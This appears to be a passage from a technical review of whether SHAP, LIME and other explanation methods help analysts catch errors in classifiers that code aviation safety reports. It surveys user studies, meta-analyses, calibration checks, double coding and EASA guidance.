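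An office could test its own wording in the same way before relying on it. It could show analysts a few explanations, each with a statement such as "Fatigue contributed to this event", and ask them to choose "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The last answer is correct, even when the explanation strongly highlights the word "tired".

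## Whether explanations help people catch a classifier's errors

An experimenter can test whether word scores help people catch errors by showing two groups the same predictions, some of them wrong, and giving only one group the scores. If the scores help, that group should get more answers right. Researchers have run such experiments with reviews, exam questions and photographs, mostly with lay participants, so the evidence for safety analysts is indirect.

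### Choosing and repairing a classifier with LIME

The most favourable results come from LIME's inventors. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two versions of a classifier for newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. They trained one on the original posts, including header words such as "Posting" and "Host", and the other after removing by hand many words that would be useless outside the newsgroups. The original version was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%), so anyone who chose by the usual test of held-out accuracy would have picked the version that did worse on the web pages.

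The participants were crowdworkers with a basic knowledge of religion and no expertise in machine learning. Each saw six documents with the two classifiers' explanations side by side, each explanation limited to six words, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. When the explanations came from LIME and the documents were selected to cover the most influential words, 89% chose the better classifier. Fewer did so when the documents were chosen at random.

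In a second experiment, crowdworkers tried to repair the worse classifier by marking words it should not use. Ten people each looked at ten explained documents, and the researchers retrained the classifier without the words each person had marked. Five new people then repeated the task on each of the ten resulting classifiers, and five more did so on each of the next 50, which produced 250 classifiers in the final round. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. The repaired classifiers did better on the web pages. Participants largely agreed on what to delete, with at least half of them picking 174 of the roughly 200 words removed over each three-round sequence.

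A safety manager deciding whether to install a classifier faces a similar but harder task. "Posting" and "Host" plainly have nothing to do with religion, and everyone in the experiment knew roughly which words do. In aviation, an explanation might highlight "reserve" in a report that the classifier has assigned to Duty Cycle. Pilots on reserve wait to be called in at short notice, so the word could be fair evidence of fatigue. But it could also come from one airline's report form, and even an expert can't tell which from the highlighting.

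The participants also knew that one of the two classifiers was better, whereas an office usually has one classifier and no such hint. All of them saw explanations before choosing, so the experiment doesn't show how much the word scores added to reading the documents. The scores probably added something, because Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study whose participants looked at many mistakes in the newsgroup data and still missed its serious problems.

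A third experiment used photographs. A classifier had learned to recognise wolves by the snow behind them, and 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning saw ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. At first, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned the snow. After they saw LIME's explanations of the same pictures, three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The explanations lowered trust in a flawed classifier, as a safety office would want. But everyone saw the explanations second, so a longer look at the same pictures may account for part of the change.

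### Hotel reviews and the benefit of agreeing

An analyst who screens reports has to judge one prediction at a time. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, tested this kind of judgment with hotel reviews, half genuine and half invented by crowdworkers. Their classifier, a linear support vector machine, was 87% accurate. Each participant judged 20 reviews with one kind of help, and 80 people received each kind. Some participants saw highlighting on the ten words with the largest weights in the classifier itself, so the highlighting did not depend on an approximation such as LIME's.

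| Help that participants received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| Predicted label | 61.9% |
| Predicted label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Predicted label and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| Predicted label and a statement that the classifier is 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| Classifier without a person | 87.0% |

Highlighting added more than ten percentage points to the predicted label alone. But the participants could gain that much simply by agreeing more often with a classifier that was far better than they were. If someone follows a share $t$ of the predictions, regardless of whether they are right, the expected accuracy is

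$$0.87\,t + 0.13\,(1-t).$$

With highlighting, participants followed 78.7% of the classifier's predictions. If they had followed correct and wrong predictions at the same rate, their accuracy would have been 71.2%. It was 72.5%, so telling correct predictions from wrong ones added only about one percentage point. The follow rate and actual accuracy imply that participants followed about 79% of the correct predictions and 74% of the wrong ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

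When Lai and Tan highlighted words at random, participants still followed 73.4% of the predictions, significantly more than when they saw the label alone. Giving participants an accuracy figure for the classifier had a similar effect, even when that figure was a false 50%. Almost any added detail seems to make people more willing to agree with the classifier.

Agreeing with the classifier more often usually improves accuracy only if the classifier is more accurate than the person. Unaided participants could hardly tell a genuine review from an invented one, but an experienced analyst can usually recognise an account of fatigue. If the analyst would label 90% of reports correctly and the classifier 80%, following the classifier more often will tend to lower the analyst's accuracy, unless the analyst does so mainly when the classifier is right.

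### Beer reviews, book reviews and law questions

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that earlier studies in which explanations seemed to help had used a model that did better alone than with a person. They therefore chose three tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. In two of them, people judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive, with help from a RoBERTa classifier that was right about 84% of them. The third task was 20 reasoning questions from preparation material for the US law school admission test, on which the model scored 65% and people in a pilot study 67%.

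The study recruited 1,626 people and analysed data from about 100 in each condition. Participants earned a bonus for accuracy and learned after each answer whether they were right. One group saw the model's answer and confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, LIME highlighted influential phrases. For the law questions, one of the researchers wrote short justifications, since no automated method could produce reasonable ones.

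People judging beer reviews were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw LIME's highlighting. In all three tasks, people working with the model did better than either could alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing the confidence.

The averages combine two opposing effects. An explanation of the model's answer made people slightly more accurate when the model was right, but less accurate on beer reviews and law questions when it was wrong. On book reviews, by contrast, people did about 5% better on the model's errors if they saw the highlighting. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of those errors were easy to spot, so participants learned to rely on the model less. They could learn this partly because they got immediate feedback, which safety analysts rarely get because nobody checks each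 label right after they accept it.

Participants' opinions of the help did not match its effect on their accuracy. On the law questions, 63% of those who saw one form of expert-written explanation found the model's assistance useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. An office that asked its analysts whether they liked the highlighting could easily mistake a similar preference for evidence of better accuracy.

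The researchers designed that form of explanation to reduce overreliance. It gave arguments for the two most likely answers when the model's confidence was low, and only for its first choice when confidence was high. People then agreed less often with doubtful predictions, which helps only if they can then find the right answer, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

The model's confidence was also useful by itself for finding errors. The researchers split each set of 50 reviews into the 25 predictions with the highest confidence and the 25 with the lowest. In both sets, the low-confidence half contained seven of the model's eight errors, while a random half would contain four on average. The sets are small, and the researchers had first adjusted the confidence to match the model's actual accuracy. Still, the result supports comparing any alarm based on highlighted words,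 such as the one in the hospital study, with a simple list of low-confidence predictions.

### Convincing evidence for wrong predictions

*Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) tested separately whether explanations expose a bad classifier, justify a prediction and help people resolve uncertain cases. The study used convolutional networks, an older type of model that detects short phrases, to classify product reviews and scientific abstracts. Crowdworkers judged the reviews, while students and graduates in science and engineering judged the abstracts. The classifier had misclassified half of the texts in each test.

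Confident answers scored 1 if correct and −1 if wrong, and less confident answers scored 0.5 or −0.5, so an average near zero means people were right about as often as they were wrong.

| Task | LIME, reviews | Random words, reviews | LIME, abstracts | Random words, abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of two classifiers | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.11 |
| Guess the predicted category when the prediction is right | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
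| Guess the predicted category when the prediction is wrong | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Find the true category when the classifier is uncertain | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.01 |

LIME did not help people choose between classifiers here, although it had worked well on the newsgroup posts, probably because the bad classifiers had different flaws. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni had stopped training one of theirs too early and trained the other on a narrow range of topics. Neither relied on a cue as obviously irrelevant as "Posting". Word scores can reveal reliance on such cues, but they may highlight much the same words for a less accurate classifier as for a good one.

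For the second task, participants saw only the three words that LIME ranked highest and guessed the category of the text they came from. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni count a high score as a success, because the words justify the prediction. But participants guessed the predicted category almost as reliably when it was wrong. An analyst trying to catch errors would want a much lower score for wrong predictions. The "pitocin" example in the hospital study showed the same danger in a single report, while this evidence comes from 50 misclassified texts per dataset.

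In the last task, people saw the classifier's probabilities and the words for and against its choice, but not the text. They mostly followed the classifier. With LIME explanations on reviews, they scored 0.50 when the classifier was right and −0.45 when it was wrong, so following it gained them nothing overall. A safety analyst can read the narrative and would surely do better, so this is the least relevant of the tests.

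Another method, which highlighted phrases instead of single words, helped the science graduates somewhat to choose between classifiers. It scored 0.24 when both classifiers were right about the abstract, but about zero when both were wrong. Readers with expertise may benefit from more context than single words provide, though apparently not when both classifiers are wrong, which is when they most need to notice a problem.

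### Why an explanation helps in one task and not in another

Highlighting raised accuracy by about ten points on hotel reviews and did nothing on beer reviews. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, account for such differences with decision theory. They begin with an ideal reader who knows how often each true label occurs with each possible set of information and always chooses the best action. If $V$ is the information available, $s$ the true label, $a$ the action and $u$ the benefit of taking that action, the ideal reader's expected benefit is

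$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_v\Bigl[\max_a \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid V=v\bigr]\Bigr].$$

Let $X$ be the report, $\hat{Y}$ the classifier's prediction and $Z$ the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that

$$R_{X,\hat{Y},Z} = R_{X,\hat{Y}}.$$

An ideal reader learns nothing new from the explanation, because a program computes it from the report and the prediction, and the reader already has both. If the reader also has all the data the classifier used, the prediction adds nothing new either.

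An explanation can help people only by drawing out something they would otherwise miss or fail to use. Suppose 80% of reports with exactly the Little Rock pilot's account belong in Duty Cycle. The ideal reader estimates 80% after reading the report, and keeps that estimate when LIME highlights "13-hour" because the account hasn't changed. A hurried analyst who missed the sentence about the long day might estimate 30%, the share for similar reports without that sentence. The highlighting could raise that analyst's estimate to 80%.

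Guo and colleagues' proof treats the classifier as fixed and concerns the true label of a report. It does not address whether the classifier relies on an airport code, which a manager might want to know. LIME runs the classifier 5,000 extra times, and those runs can reveal something about it that a single report and prediction cannot. The proof therefore limits how much word scores can help an analyst check labels more than it limits their use in inspecting the classifier, the use for which Ribeiro and colleagues reported successes.

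Guo and colleagues also reanalysed the hotel, beer and book experiments to estimate how much each kind of explanation changed people's accuracy compared with no explanation.

| Task and explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews, highlighted words | +0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Hotel reviews, similar reviews | +0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Hotel reviews, random highlighting | +0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
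| Book reviews, LIME for the predicted answer | +0.01 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| Beer reviews, LIME for the predicted answer | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.00 |

On hotel reviews, people without explanations used only about a fifth of the information in the texts about the right answer, so they could have used much more. On beer and book reviews, the explanations contained almost no information that people had not already used. Guo and colleagues conclude that an analysis like theirs could have predicted the disappointing result before the experiment.

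The result for random highlighting complicates their account of the hotel reviews. Highlighting random words reveals nothing, yet it produced 7 of the 10 points gained. That part of the gain must come from people agreeing more often with a good classifier. At most about three points can come from what the meaningful highlights revealed, and the confidence intervals overlap so much that even this is uncertain.

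Coding incident narratives is probably closer to judging beer reviews than to spotting invented hotel reviews. An expert who reads "we were tired" needs no help to see its relevance. Highlighting is most likely to help when a long narrative contains one important sentence that is easy to miss, such as the Little Rock pilot's late mention of his 13-hour day. Even then, the sentence has to fall within the text the classifier processes, and a keyword search for "hours" or "rest" might find it as easily.

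Guo and colleagues also compared explanations of a model that reads chest X-rays. LIME and SHAP scores alone carried less information about the diagnosis than similar past cases did. Showing an analyst two earlier reports, one from the predicted category and one from another, might therefore be more useful than showing word scores. But similar reviews did slightly worse than highlighting in the hotel experiment, so this advantage may not carry over to text.

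### Averages over many experiments

Guo and colleagues support their case with *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. They mistakenly describe it as a meta-analysis of 370 studies. An effect size expresses a difference in performance in standard deviations, so that results on different scales can be compared.

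Across the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues compared, people with AI help did better on average than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23. Explanations made no significant difference to either result, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers put less emphasis on them. The experiments also differed in tasks, participants and models, so the comparison can't show what explanations do in any one setting. The beer-review experiment is better evidence of that because it used randomised groups, and it had similar results.

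The relative skill of people and AI mattered much more. When the AI was better alone, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. When people were better alone, the combination beat them by 0.46 standard deviations. One set of experiments tested two tasks with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People identifying birds went from 81% accuracy alone to 90% with the AI's help. People spotting fake hotel reviews went from 55% to 69%, still below the AI's own accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to rely on the AI. If so, experienced analysts could benefit from a classifier even if its word scores add nothing.

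*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer analysis, is more favourable to explanations. It used AI agents to find and analyse 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. AI improved people's performance over working alone by more in experiments where it gave explanations. But the researchers excluded experiments with simple classifiers, and a generative model's explanations may be written arguments instead of word scores. People can also gain more by agreeing more often with a model that is better than they are, as they did with hotel reviews. The analysis is exploratory, and the researchers warn that it does not establish whether explanations caused the larger gains.

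### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In most of these experiments, people looked for wrong predictions. A shortcut is harder to find because it can produce correct predictions for months, and the people inspecting the classifier may not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by training image models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on a cue if adding the cue to other images changed the prediction to the category linked to that cue more than 85% of the time.

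In the study's user experiment, 200 participants rated how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group that the classifier might rely on shortcuts and described the possible cues, but gave the other group no warning. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or only the predictions. One kind was SmoothGrad, a gradient-based method that highlights parts of an image much as LIME highlights words.

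None of the explanations helped people who didn't know what to look for detect that a classifier relied on a shortcut. Among people who did know, only explanations that measure how much a model depends on a concept the user names in advance helped, and only for visible cues. Highlighting parts of the image did not reliably help even this group.

The researchers' tests without participants help to explain why. On images that did not contain the cue, explanations of a model with the shortcut looked too similar to those of a normal model to tell apart, so someone who inspected only such images would have no reason to suspect the shortcut. The highlighting methods also raised false alarms by marking a cue in models that did not rely on it.

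An airport code is easier to spot in an explanation than a blurred image background, because the code is a separate item in a list of words and the blur has no obvious location in the picture. But the analyst still has to open a report that contains the code. If it appears in 1% of reports, there is about a 61% chance that none of the reports in a random sample of 50 will contain it. LIME's method of selecting reports that cover the most influential words could improve the odds of finding one.

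Other shortcuts in text are as hard to see as a blurred background. Suppose a classifier recognised mechanics' reports by their missing words, as in the earlier Maintenance example. An analyst who did not already suspect the writing style would probably take highlighted words such as "found" and "replaced" for sensible evidence.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts, and it proposes a way to compare all types of explanation method on this task. A safety office would still need to test any method that passes this comparison with people, because an analyst may overlook a difference that a measurement can detect.

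### Clinicians' trust and specialists' satisfaction

Clinicians, who have expertise and are responsible for the outcome, resemble safety analysts more closely than crowdworkers do. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, showed explanations to 39 nurses and physicians in critical care and hospital medicine. The model used vital signs and laboratory results, rather than text, to estimate the risk that a patient would die or need intensive care within 24 hours.

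Each clinician considered five invented patients and saw three kinds of explanation for each. The first used Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based alternative to SHAP, to score every measurement. The second showed which measurements would have to change to lower the predicted risk below the threshold, and the third gave a rule, such as a high heart rate combined with a high breathing rate. After each explanation, the clinicians said whether it had increased their trust in the model and understanding of it, and they could revise their list of the five most important measurements.

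All three kinds increased stated trust and understanding, and the scores had the largest effect. They also led clinicians to change which measurements they considered important. Brown and colleagues recommend that developers prioritize explanations of this type. Nearly half of the participants preferred to see several kinds together.

The study can't show whether the added trust was deserved. The model rated all five patients as high risk, and a physician on the research team had confirmed that they would appear so. Clinicians had no false alarms to reject, so an explanation that made them accept every prediction would have looked as good as one that helped them judge. The changes to the lists of measurements are also hard to interpret, because nobody scored them against a right answer. They show that explanations influence experts' thinking, which could help or hurt depending on whether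 the model is right.

Specialists who produce explanations are less satisfied with them. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people who worked on language technology, ten in industry and five at universities. Eight had used SHAP and seven had used LIME. Only four of the 15 said their explanation methods were sufficient for their goals.

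Those goals were mostly to justify a model's output and win the trust of users or clients. One interviewee, a data scientist at a consultancy, wanted to "remove the blockage of the AI implementations and reassure the clients". Explanations may well do this, since people in the other studies readily agreed with a model when its output was explained. But reassuring clients does not necessarily make them better at noticing when the model is wrong.

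The interviewees also struggled to judge whether an explanation was good. They lacked agreed measures and examples with known answers, and some had to interpret explanations in fields they did not know, such as medicine. A safety analyst, by contrast, knows the subject well enough to question a highlighted word but usually has no training in how the software calculated the word's score. Dhaini and colleagues interviewed too few people to estimate how common dissatisfaction is, and they recorded opinions instead of testing how well the methods worked. Such opinions can be wrong in either direction. In Baer and colleagues' study, many people believed they understood an AI that they could hardly predict.

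## What a safety office needs besides SHAP and LIME before relying on a classifier

SHAP and LIME can help analysts find errors only in the predictions they examine. Suppose an office receives 10,000 reports, of which 100 describe a particular hazard. The classifier flags 160 reports and is right about 80 of them, so its precision is 50%, its recall is 80%, and it misses 20 reports. An analyst who studies the explanations for all 160 flagged reports might spot every false alarm and still learn nothing about the 20 misses. LIME could also explain the prediction for a missed report, but someone would have to open that report first, and the classifier is meant to save analysts from opening every report.

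### Looking for missed reports

The classifier leaves 9,840 reports unflagged, and about one in 492 of them is a miss. An analyst who reads 500 of them at random has a 35% chance of finding no misses, and would have to read about 1,370 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The analyst can use the classifier's probabilities to narrow the search for missed hazard reports. Suppose 15 of the 20 misses are among the 500 unflagged reports with the highest probabilities. Reading those 500 raises the number of hazard reports found from 80 to 95. The office still needs to sample the other 9,340 at random, because an unfamiliar phrase can give a hazard report a very low probability. If the analyst reads a random 1,000 of these and finds no hazard reports, the office can be 95% confident only that the 9,340 contain no more than about 26 misses, and so that it has found at least 79% of all hazard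 reports.

A keyword search is another way to check for reports the classifier missed. If a search for a hazard's usual words finds 40 reports that do describe the hazard, and the classifier flagged 32 of them, its recall on those reports is 80%. Its recall for the whole category is probably lower, because reports with the usual words are also the easiest for it to classify.

Analysts may overlook a classifier's miss even when they open the report. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes a similar risk in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. In one example, software looks for damage in thermal images of aircraft structures, and EASA warns that inspectors may check less thoroughly where the software finds no defect. An office could reduce this risk by mixing sampled reports with flagged ones and hiding the classifier's output until the analyst has chosen a category.

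### Test results for each category on newer reports

SHAP and LIME score the words behind a single prediction, so a safety office also needs to test the classifier on labelled reports to see how often it is right. The test should use reports from after the training period. A random split puts reports from the same months, and sometimes about the same event, in both the training and test sets, which makes the classifier look more accurate than it will be on next year's reports.

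Each category also needs enough test cases. If the classifier finds 80 of 100 hazard reports, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is 71% to 87%. If it finds 8 of 10, the interval is 49% to 94%, which is too wide to base a decision on. The office should also check recall separately for reports from mechanics. These make up only about 3% of ASRS reports, so the classifier could do badly on them without much effect on its overall recall.

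Test results also go out of date. In its concept paper, EASA asks developers to build in checks that a system's inputs stay within the range and distribution for which its performance is assured. For incident narratives, an office could track the share of words that never appeared in the training data, the length of reports and the mix of reporters. A sudden change might only reflect an airline's new report form, but it would be a reason to label some recent reports and repeat the test.

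### Probabilities that match the error rate

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that about 70% of the reports to which it gives a probability of 0.7 belong to the category. If the classifier in the example were perfectly calibrated, the probabilities of its 9,840 unflagged reports would average 0.002 and add up to 20, the number of misses. A safety office can therefore estimate misses from calibrated probabilities, but not from word scores.

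Calibrated probabilities also help an office decide which reports to refer to an analyst. If reading a report costs $C$ and missing a hazard costs $M$, reading is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C}{M}.$$

If reading a report takes five minutes and the office would spend up to 250 minutes to avoid one miss, analysts should read every report with a probability above 0.02 (5/250). If 300 unflagged reports exceed that threshold, the extra reading takes 25 hours.

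The threshold is reliable only if the probabilities are well calibrated. If reports with a stated probability of 0.01 belong to the category 3% of the time, the office will leave unread reports that it should read under its own rule. Developers can correct such errors using labelled reports that they kept out of training, but they need many reports with low stated probabilities, where hazards are scarce. Calibration alone also doesn't make a classifier useful. In the example, a program that gave every report a probability of 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell one report from another.

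EASA's concept paper calls for an indication of confidence in a system's output, and for monitoring whether that confidence stays within specified limits. If the office refers only low-confidence predictions to analysts, it will still miss errors made with high confidence. A classifier that mislabels 13 hours' rest as fatigue may assign that label very high confidence, so the office should also review a sample of the highest-confidence predictions.

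### Two experts coding the same reports

All these checks need correct labels, but experts disagree about which labels are correct. Suppose two analysts independently code the same 1,000 reports. Each puts 20 reports in a rare category, but only 12 reports are in both sets. Their overall agreement is 98.4%, because they agree that most reports don't belong in the category. Of the 28 reports that at least one analyst put there, they agree on 43%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is 0.59.

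Without double coding, in which two analysts label the same reports, an office might blame a classifier for missing 40% of one analyst's labels when a second analyst would have missed just as many. Double coding also shows which definitions need rewriting. Neither analyst should see the classifier's prediction before labeling, because it could lead both to make the same mistake.

### Similar reports from the past

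A search system can show an analyst past reports that resemble a new one. The analyst can read them, see how colleagues coded them and judge whether the comparison is fair. An office could also search the unflagged reports for close matches to its 80 confirmed hazard reports. This might find missed hazard reports that a keyword search would not.

Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, use past reports as evidence in this way. Their system generates hazard scenarios for analysts to consider, rather than coding reports, and links each scenario to the most similar ASRS reports. They compare coded factors using Jaccard similarity, the number of factors two records share divided by the number that appear in either. Two records with four factors each, three of them shared, have a similarity of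 3/5, or 0.6.

Shared codes don't guarantee that two events are alike. In one example in the paper, the record's codes list a failed flight control computer during climb, but its narrative describes a warning about the wing's slats on approach. The discussion below it describes a third problem, a pilot who could not reduce power. Perhaps someone combined different records by mistake. An analyst who read the narrative would notice the discrepancy, but a similarity score based on the codes would not reveal it.

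A search for similar reports provides evidence about the right category, but usually not about how the classifier reached its answer. The reports it returns may also repeat old coding errors. If analysts have always put a certain kind of report in the wrong category, the search will return several examples that appear to confirm that category.

### Rules that connect the categories

Some predictions are suspicious because of the categories they combine. In *NASP-T*, Al Machot and Al Machot (2025) trained transformers on ASRS reports using rules such as "if engine failure, then emergency landing". They based the rules on aviation knowledge and on how often labels occurred together in the training data, and gave each rule a weight, such as 0.85.

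The rules affect training in two ways. If a training report has the engine failure label but not the emergency landing label, the method adds a copy of the report with both. Training also penalises the model for each rule it breaks. Averaged over rules and reports, the penalty is

$$\beta\,\omega\,\max(0,\;p_a - p_b),$$

where $p_a$ is the probability of the condition, $p_b$ is the probability of the consequence, $\omega$ is the rule's weight and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the model gives engine failure 0.9 and emergency landing 0.3, the difference is 0.6. The model can reduce it by raising the second probability or lowering the first.

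Al Machot and Al Machot tested DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and DeBERTa (a newer related model) on 7,077 reports. Micro-F1 pools the decisions for all categories, while macro-F1 averages the categories' separate scores, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

| Model and penalty strength | Rule violations | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, no rules | 323 | 0.632 | 0.589 |
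| DistilBERT, 0.1 | 332 | 0.629 | 0.587 |
| DistilBERT, 0.5 | 101 | 0.630 | 0.589 |
| DistilBERT, 0.9 | 44 | 0.632 | 0.588 |
| DeBERTa, no rules | 1,159 | 0.506 | 0.448 |
| DeBERTa, 0.1 | 797 | 0.548 | 0.487 |
| DeBERTa, 0.5 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.067 |
| DeBERTa, 0.9 | 0 | 0.296 | 0.073 |

The strongest penalty removed 86% of DistilBERT's violations with little change in its accuracy. DeBERTa reached zero violations only by becoming almost useless. Its scores are consistent with a model that assigns a few common categories to nearly every report, which would easily satisfy the rules.

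Fewer violations are not always better, because the rules have exceptions. For example, an engine can fail at the gate, where no landing follows. If 0.85 is the share of engine-failure reports in the training data that also carry the emergency landing label, the coders broke that rule 15% of the time, and a classifier that matched their labels perfectly would do the same. Adding copies with both labels trains the model to label these exceptions differently from the coders. Without the number of violations in the coders' own labels, a safety office can't tell whether 44 is too many or too few.

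The rules could still be useful for flagging predictions to review. When a prediction breaks a rule, the analyst has a specific reason to reread the report, in terms a pilot would understand. This check also works on new reports that nobody has labelled. But with a micro-F1 of about 0.63, the classifier makes many errors that break no rule, and the rules don't show whether it relied on an airport code.

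### Models built to be interpreted

Another approach is to build the explanation into the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* presents Steerling-8B, a general-purpose model with eight billion parameters. Before producing an output, it passes its internal signals through a layer of human-readable concepts. The contributions of these concepts add up exactly to the output's score, so nobody has to estimate them from altered copies of the input. An automated process created the more than 33,000 concepts by tagging millions of documents.

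*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that its model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similarly sized open models, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much training computation. The model's training also included masked text, which removes one of the main objections to running SHAP on an ordinary classifier.

An exact breakdown can still leave much unexplained, because part of the model's output comes from signals without a named concept. For example, a hypothetical classifier of this type might give a Duty Cycle score of 2.7, with 1.2 from "tiredness", 0.6 from "work schedules" and 0.9 from unnamed signals. An analyst would know that a third of the score was unexplained, which is more than they would learn from LIME, but not whether an airport code had contributed to that third.

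The concept names can also mislead. For example, a concept called "fatigue" might cover both metal fatigue and pilot fatigue. Steerling's concepts come from web pages, computer code, mathematics and academic writing, so some aviation concepts may be missing or too broad. An office would need to test the names on its own reports.

The model can also trace an output to related training data. For a report classifier, this could be more useful than another set of word scores. For example, an engineer could use it to find the training reports behind a misleading cue, such as "handpiece" in the medical device study.

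### Generative models that give their own reasons

Aviation organisations are also adopting models that both choose categories and write text. In *AI and Data 4 Safety*, Powel, who heads safety data management at EASA, presents the agency's plans for AI tools that summarise occurrence reports, fill in mandatory fields, update records and propose risk classes. EASA received 18,000 reports in 2024, including follow-ups. Reporting in its member states doubled in eight years without a matching increase in staff. Powel says some airlines already use similar tools to meet their reporting obligations.

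A generative model can support a code with a quotation from the report, which looks more helpful than words highlighted by SHAP or LIME. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* tested this on 300 NTSB narratives. The model had to extract safety concepts in eight categories, such as hazards and human factors, identify the relations between them and quote evidence. Experts' reference answers contained 3,763 concepts and 467 relations.

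The researchers compared several ways of instructing the model. Showing it four annotated examples similar to the new narrative gave the best F1 for concepts, 32%. The best F1 for relations was only 7%. With similar examples, 59% of the model's quotations appeared word for word in the narrative, compared with 54% when it always saw the same four examples. The other quotations might be inventions or harmless paraphrases, so an analyst would have to check them.

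SmolLM2 has only 1.7 billion parameters, so these scores are weak evidence of what the strongest models can do. On 35 of the narratives, the larger Qwen3-8B reached 51% for concepts and 35% for relations. A model of any size could quote a narrative accurately and still give a bad reason for its label. For example, it could quote "the first officer had four hours' rest" as evidence for Resource Deficiency, the category for faulty or missing equipment. A text search would confirm that the words are in the narrative, but only someone who knew the category would see that they support a different label.

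Checking a model's output also does not reveal what the model left out. The SmolLM2 paper describes a system by Xiang and colleagues whose extracted causes were at least 95% accurate when checked against 50 accident reports. That figure covers only the causes the system extracted, so a missed cause would not lower it. To find missed causes, an office would need experts to list the causes independently, just as it needs to read unflagged reports to find missed hazards.

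None of this shows that the quoted words led the model to its answer. The SmolLM2 researchers measured accuracy, quotation, format and relations, but not faithfulness. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that a model's written reasoning can be plausible even if it didn't produce the answer. These studies therefore give no reason to think written reasons are more faithful than SHAP or LIME, though a quotation is easier to check.

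An analyst could test a quotation the same way as a highlighted word, by deleting it and running the model again, though similar evidence elsewhere in the report could hide the quotation's effect.

Powel is also concerned about tools that are consistent with one another. If an airline's AI rewrites a report and a regulator's AI then summarises it, the two might "smooth the data" until important details disappear. Serious accidents often involve unusual circumstances, or ordinary ones in an unusual combination. A summary that left out the Little Rock pilot's lack of food might read better, but it could make a valuable detail impossible to find. Analysts could not detect the omission from word scores for the summary, so they need access to the original narrative.

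### What European regulators ask for

EASA's concept paper distinguishes explanations for developers, certifiers and investigators from explanations for the people who use a system at work. Developers need to connect inputs with outputs, find bias and rule out unintended behaviour, while users need understandable, relevant and timely information. The paper also says that explanation is impractical without confidence in the model's performance, so an office that follows it would test the classifier before using explanations to build trust.

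*Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) lists SHAP and LIME among the technical choices that developers make early in a design. What to show operators, when and for how long are separate questions. The paper's example is an assistant that suggests to air traffic controllers at Alicante the order in which aircraft should use the runway. Controllers can take in the shortest display in under five seconds and open more detail if they have time.

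Venditti and colleagues' assistant for air traffic controllers predicts arrival times with XGBoost. SHAP can explain this model, but the controllers get short explanations written by fixed rules, which typically give the time an aircraft is expected to use the runway. A report classifier could similarly show analysts the category, its probability and a relevant sentence, and keep word scores for people who inspect the model. Venditti and colleagues had tested their design with controllers only in early sessions, so it isn't yet clear whether such displays improve decisions.

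It is not yet settled whether EASA's requirements will cover a back-office classifier. Its concept paper applies to safety-related uses of machine learning, and lists flight operations, maintenance and air traffic management among the main areas. It also names safety report capture and automatic risk classification as possible uses, but both entries are still to be written. The guidance is not binding and covers only models that stay fixed after approval. Powel says EASA will continuously retrain its own coding tools using feedback from staff.

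In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests the more practical test of whether someone fully and independently verifies a tool's outputs. If so, the tool may not need formal qualification. If people rely on its outputs in a safety-related activity without that verification, the tool should meet requirements that match the risk.

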